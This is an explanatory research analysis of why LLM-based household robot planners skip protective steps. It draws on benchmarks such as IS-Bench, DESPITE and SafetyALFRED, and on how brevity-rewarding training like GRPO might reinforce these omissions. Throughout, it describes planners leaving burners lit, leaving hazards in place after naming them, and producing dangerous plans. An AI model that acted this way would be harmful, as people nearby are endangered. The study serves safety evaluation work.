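Giving GPT-4o the exact conditions almost eliminated its missed pre-cautions and doubled the share of tasks it completed safely, from 33.8% to 67.5%. This suggests that missed pre-cautions come mainly from undetected hazards, at least in strong models. If GPT-4o had already identified the oil as a hazard and left it by the burner to save an action, the exact conditions should have helped much less. InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model, still met only 50.7% of pre-cautions with the exact conditions, so providing information about a hazard isn't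 always enough.

The evidence is weaker for post-cautions, such as turning off the stove. When the prompt gave the exact conditions, GPT-4o still missed 10% of them, down from 18.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed slightly more than before. Missing information about the conditions can't explain these omissions. A tendency to end plans early could, but so could failed runs that ended before the planner reached the protective step. Safety recall includes failed tasks, and GPT-4o failed almost a quarter of its tasks with this prompt.

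The prompt with the exact conditions also required the planner to deal with the hazards it pointed out. Turning off the stove then becomes part of the task, so even a planner trained to be brief has a reason to include it. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the effect of information alone. They trained small models to warn planners about hazards. In one experiment, they gave three planners warnings at the risky steps of IS-Bench tasks with pre-cautions. Each warning named a type of risk and described the hazard.

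When the warning was right about both the hazard and the type of risk, the planner chose the same remedy as human annotators 90.4% of the time. This fell to 78.5% when only the type of risk was wrong, 58.6% when only the hazard was wrong, and 28.4% when both were wrong. The warnings were probably right more often about obvious hazards, which planners handle better anyway, so the information in the warnings may explain only part of the difference. Still, planners seem to usually take the protective step once they know what the danger is.

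The prompt that asked for reasoning about risks raised safety recall by an average of 9.3 percentage points across all the models but lowered task success by 9.4. Most of the benefit was in pre-cautions, where recall rose by 19.3 points. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 81.3% to 53.8%, and the share of tasks it completed safely didn't change.

This matters because length pressure might remove a planner's reasoning rather than its actions. If thinking about risks helps a planner notice the oil, training that shortens its reasoning could make it overlook the oil, and the problem would not show up when the prompt mentions the oil. The high recall with exact conditions is therefore evidence against the idea that planners leave out steps they know about, but not against the idea that they have stopped looking for hazards. For post-cautions, reasoning made no clear improvement in the three planners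 in the table, but Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 66.2% to 82.0% with reasoning.

### The cost of a protective step

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested whether planners miss protective steps more often when those steps take more actions. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 planning tasks with physical dangers or breaches of privacy and social norms. The planner receives a formal description of the scene, which may state that a child is near the table. It doesn't receive the rules that define the danger. A program then checks whether the plan reaches the goal and avoids the danger. Redundant actions don't lower the score, so the scoring doesn't reward short plans.

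In a simplified example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. Moving to the table and leaving the knife there takes two actions. A plan that includes putting the knife in a drawer and closing the drawer takes four. Zhang and colleagues call the difference, here two actions, the safety effort. In a typical DESPITE task, the unsafe plan takes about five actions and the safe plan takes one more.

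Planners that reach almost every goal can still miss the danger often. The researchers tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4% of them, but its plans were dangerous on 28.7% (28.3% according to the paper's abstract). GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting was the safest, avoiding the danger in 81.4% of its working plans, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

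Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on the whole benchmark and compared the tasks where all seven failed to avoid the danger with those where none failed. Safety effort was 0.63 standard deviations higher in the tasks where all seven failed, a medium-sized difference. Safety effort had almost no connection with whether the models could reach the goal.

The brevity account predicts this pattern, but a planner that overlooks the child would also produce it. It would leave the knife on the table because that reaches the goal, and would have no reason to open the drawer. If the safe plan took no extra actions, the same planner might choose it by chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute their result to a lack of awareness of danger.

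The data could separate the two explanations because every task includes a formal description of its danger. Researchers could give planners this description and check whether they still missed the precautions that take more steps more often. If they did, failing to notice the danger couldn't be the reason.

In another experiment, the researchers added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the options in each of 50 tasks, without changing how many extra steps safety required. Across seven models, the share of safe plans fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5-mini still reached the goal almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. Distraction explains this drop better than a reluctance to add steps, which wouldn't make the model's plans more dangerous when the list of options grew.

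DESPITE also provides some evidence about lost reasoning. The researchers tested versions of three open-weight models with and without a reasoning trace and scored how often each model's plans avoided danger, whether or not the plans would work.

| Model | Avoids danger without a reasoning trace | Avoids danger with a reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 46.4% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.0% | 56.3% |
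| Qwen3-Next-80B | 50.0% | 49.8% |

If removing the whole trace lowers these models' scores by about 10 points at most, shortening it would probably lower them by less. The difference between two OpenAI models is larger. GPT-5 scores 81.4% at its highest reasoning setting, while GPT-5.1 scores 54.5% without reasoning. But other differences between the models could account for part of that gap, and OpenAI's published descriptions of their training are too general to rule this out.

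### Hazards that planners recognise but leave in place

*SafetyALFRED* suggests that planners can fail to act on hazards they are able to recognize. The test adds six kinds of hazard to simulated kitchens and gives each model two roles. As a safety judge, the model names any hazard in the scene. As a planner, it chooses the next action in a household task, with instructions to deal with all hazards before continuing. Given both an image and a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 92.5% of the hazards as a judge but took the right action against only 60.1% as a planner.

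| Hazard | Named as a judge, with description | Removed as a planner, image only | Removed as a planner, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit burner | 100% | 29.4% | 100% |
| Metal or flammable object in microwave | 100% | 14.3% | 92.9% |
| Open refrigerator | 100% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Object in sink that water would damage | 85.7% | 7.1% | 35.7% |
| Object on dirty floor | 92.9% | 35.7% | 28.6% |
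| Open cabinet | 76.5% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

Each hazardous scene has one correct next action, so the number of actions can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro turned off every lit burner but closed so few cabinets. The burner results alone are strong evidence that perception matters, because adding the text description raised the success rate from 29.4% to 100% even though turning off the burner took the same number of actions either way.

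The figures for individual hazards are uncertain because the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples. The 11.8% for cabinets is probably 2 out of 17. The scoring is also strict, giving a planner no credit for closing the cabinet later. When used as a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 87.1% of scenes where the researchers had added none, so some of its correct answers may come from a tendency to flag anything suspicious.

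The researchers reviewed 162 errors by hand. In 55 of them, the most common type, the model identified the hazard when acting as a judge but ignored it when planning. For example, one model reported a phone in the sink when asked about safety, but as a planner it reported that there were no hazards and turned on the tap. In many of these cases, the planner's description of the scene left out the hazard. In another 43 errors, the model failed to perceive the hazard in either role.

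Giving the planner the judge's answer helped only partly. Qwen3-VL-32B removed 19.7% of hazards on its own and 32.5% with the judge's answer. The judge, a second copy of the same model, could identify 57.2%, so the planner left almost a quarter of all hazards in place after the judge had identified them. The judge's answer raised the planner's success with dangerous objects in the microwave from 0.7% to 71.1% but lowered its success with lit burners from 71.2% to 43.7%.

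Some of these failures fit the brevity account, because the planner went on with its task despite the warning. When models failed to close a cabinet, 79% of their actions went towards the task, such as walking to an object it mentioned. A planner trained to finish quickly might do this, but so might one that had learned from demonstrations without hazards. When models failed to turn off a burner, however, 73% of their actions involved picking up or turning off an unrelated object, which saved no steps and looks more like confusion.

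### What length pressure could still explain

These tests weaken the fourth link in the claim, that brevity has a large effect compared with other causes, because so many of the omissions come from unnoticed hazards. They don't rule out some effect, though. Every prompt in IS-Bench included at least a general safety reminder, which may have counteracted a habit of leaving things out, so the results don't show what the same planners would do if told only to cook noodles. The researchers also tested the models without retraining them, so any brevity learned in training was present in every condition.

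Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, show how much a planner can improve without new training. They gave a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a memory that tracks the state of objects and alerts it when a rule detects a hazard. Some rules apply just before a risky action, such as putting food on a dusty plate. Others cover lasting hazards, such as a running tap or a lit stove, which the planner must deal with before finishing. The memory raised the rate of safe success on IS-Bench by 30.3%. The alerts include advice on how and when to remove the hazard, so the improvement doesn't come only from noticing more hazards.

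The nearest evidence on the latest general models comes from a test of ordinary task completion. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and six other models on 870 household tasks. Planners had to look for relevant objects, check whether their actions had worked and recover from failures. The strongest model completed 50.5% of the tasks in one simulator and 35.1% in the other. Success depends only on the goal conditions, so the test doesn't count protective steps.

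Wei and colleagues found that planners had trouble retaining what they had seen. Task completion rates for two open-weight models rose by 11.1 to 28.6 percentage points when a separate program stored their observations and checked the result of each action. Poor memory would also make lasting hazards easy to miss, and it fits the earlier case in which GPT-6 Astra left a refrigerator open for several minutes.

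Length pressure could also make these omissions more common, whatever first caused them, because a penalty on each action reinforces omissions a planner already makes sometimes. If a planner left the stove on in 10% of its successful noodle plans, a group of 16 successful attempts would include at least one such plan 81% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed post-cautions in general at close to that 10% rate.

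For pre-cautions, the penalty would fall on the few plans that include them. Suppose 3 of 16 successful plans use an extra action to move the oil away from the burner, a share close to GPT-4o's recall for pre-cautions. With GRPO, each of those 3 plans would get an advantage of −2.08, and each of the other 13 would get +0.48. The planner may at first have left the oil in place because it failed to detect it, but training would then also discourage the attempts in which it detected the oil and moved it.
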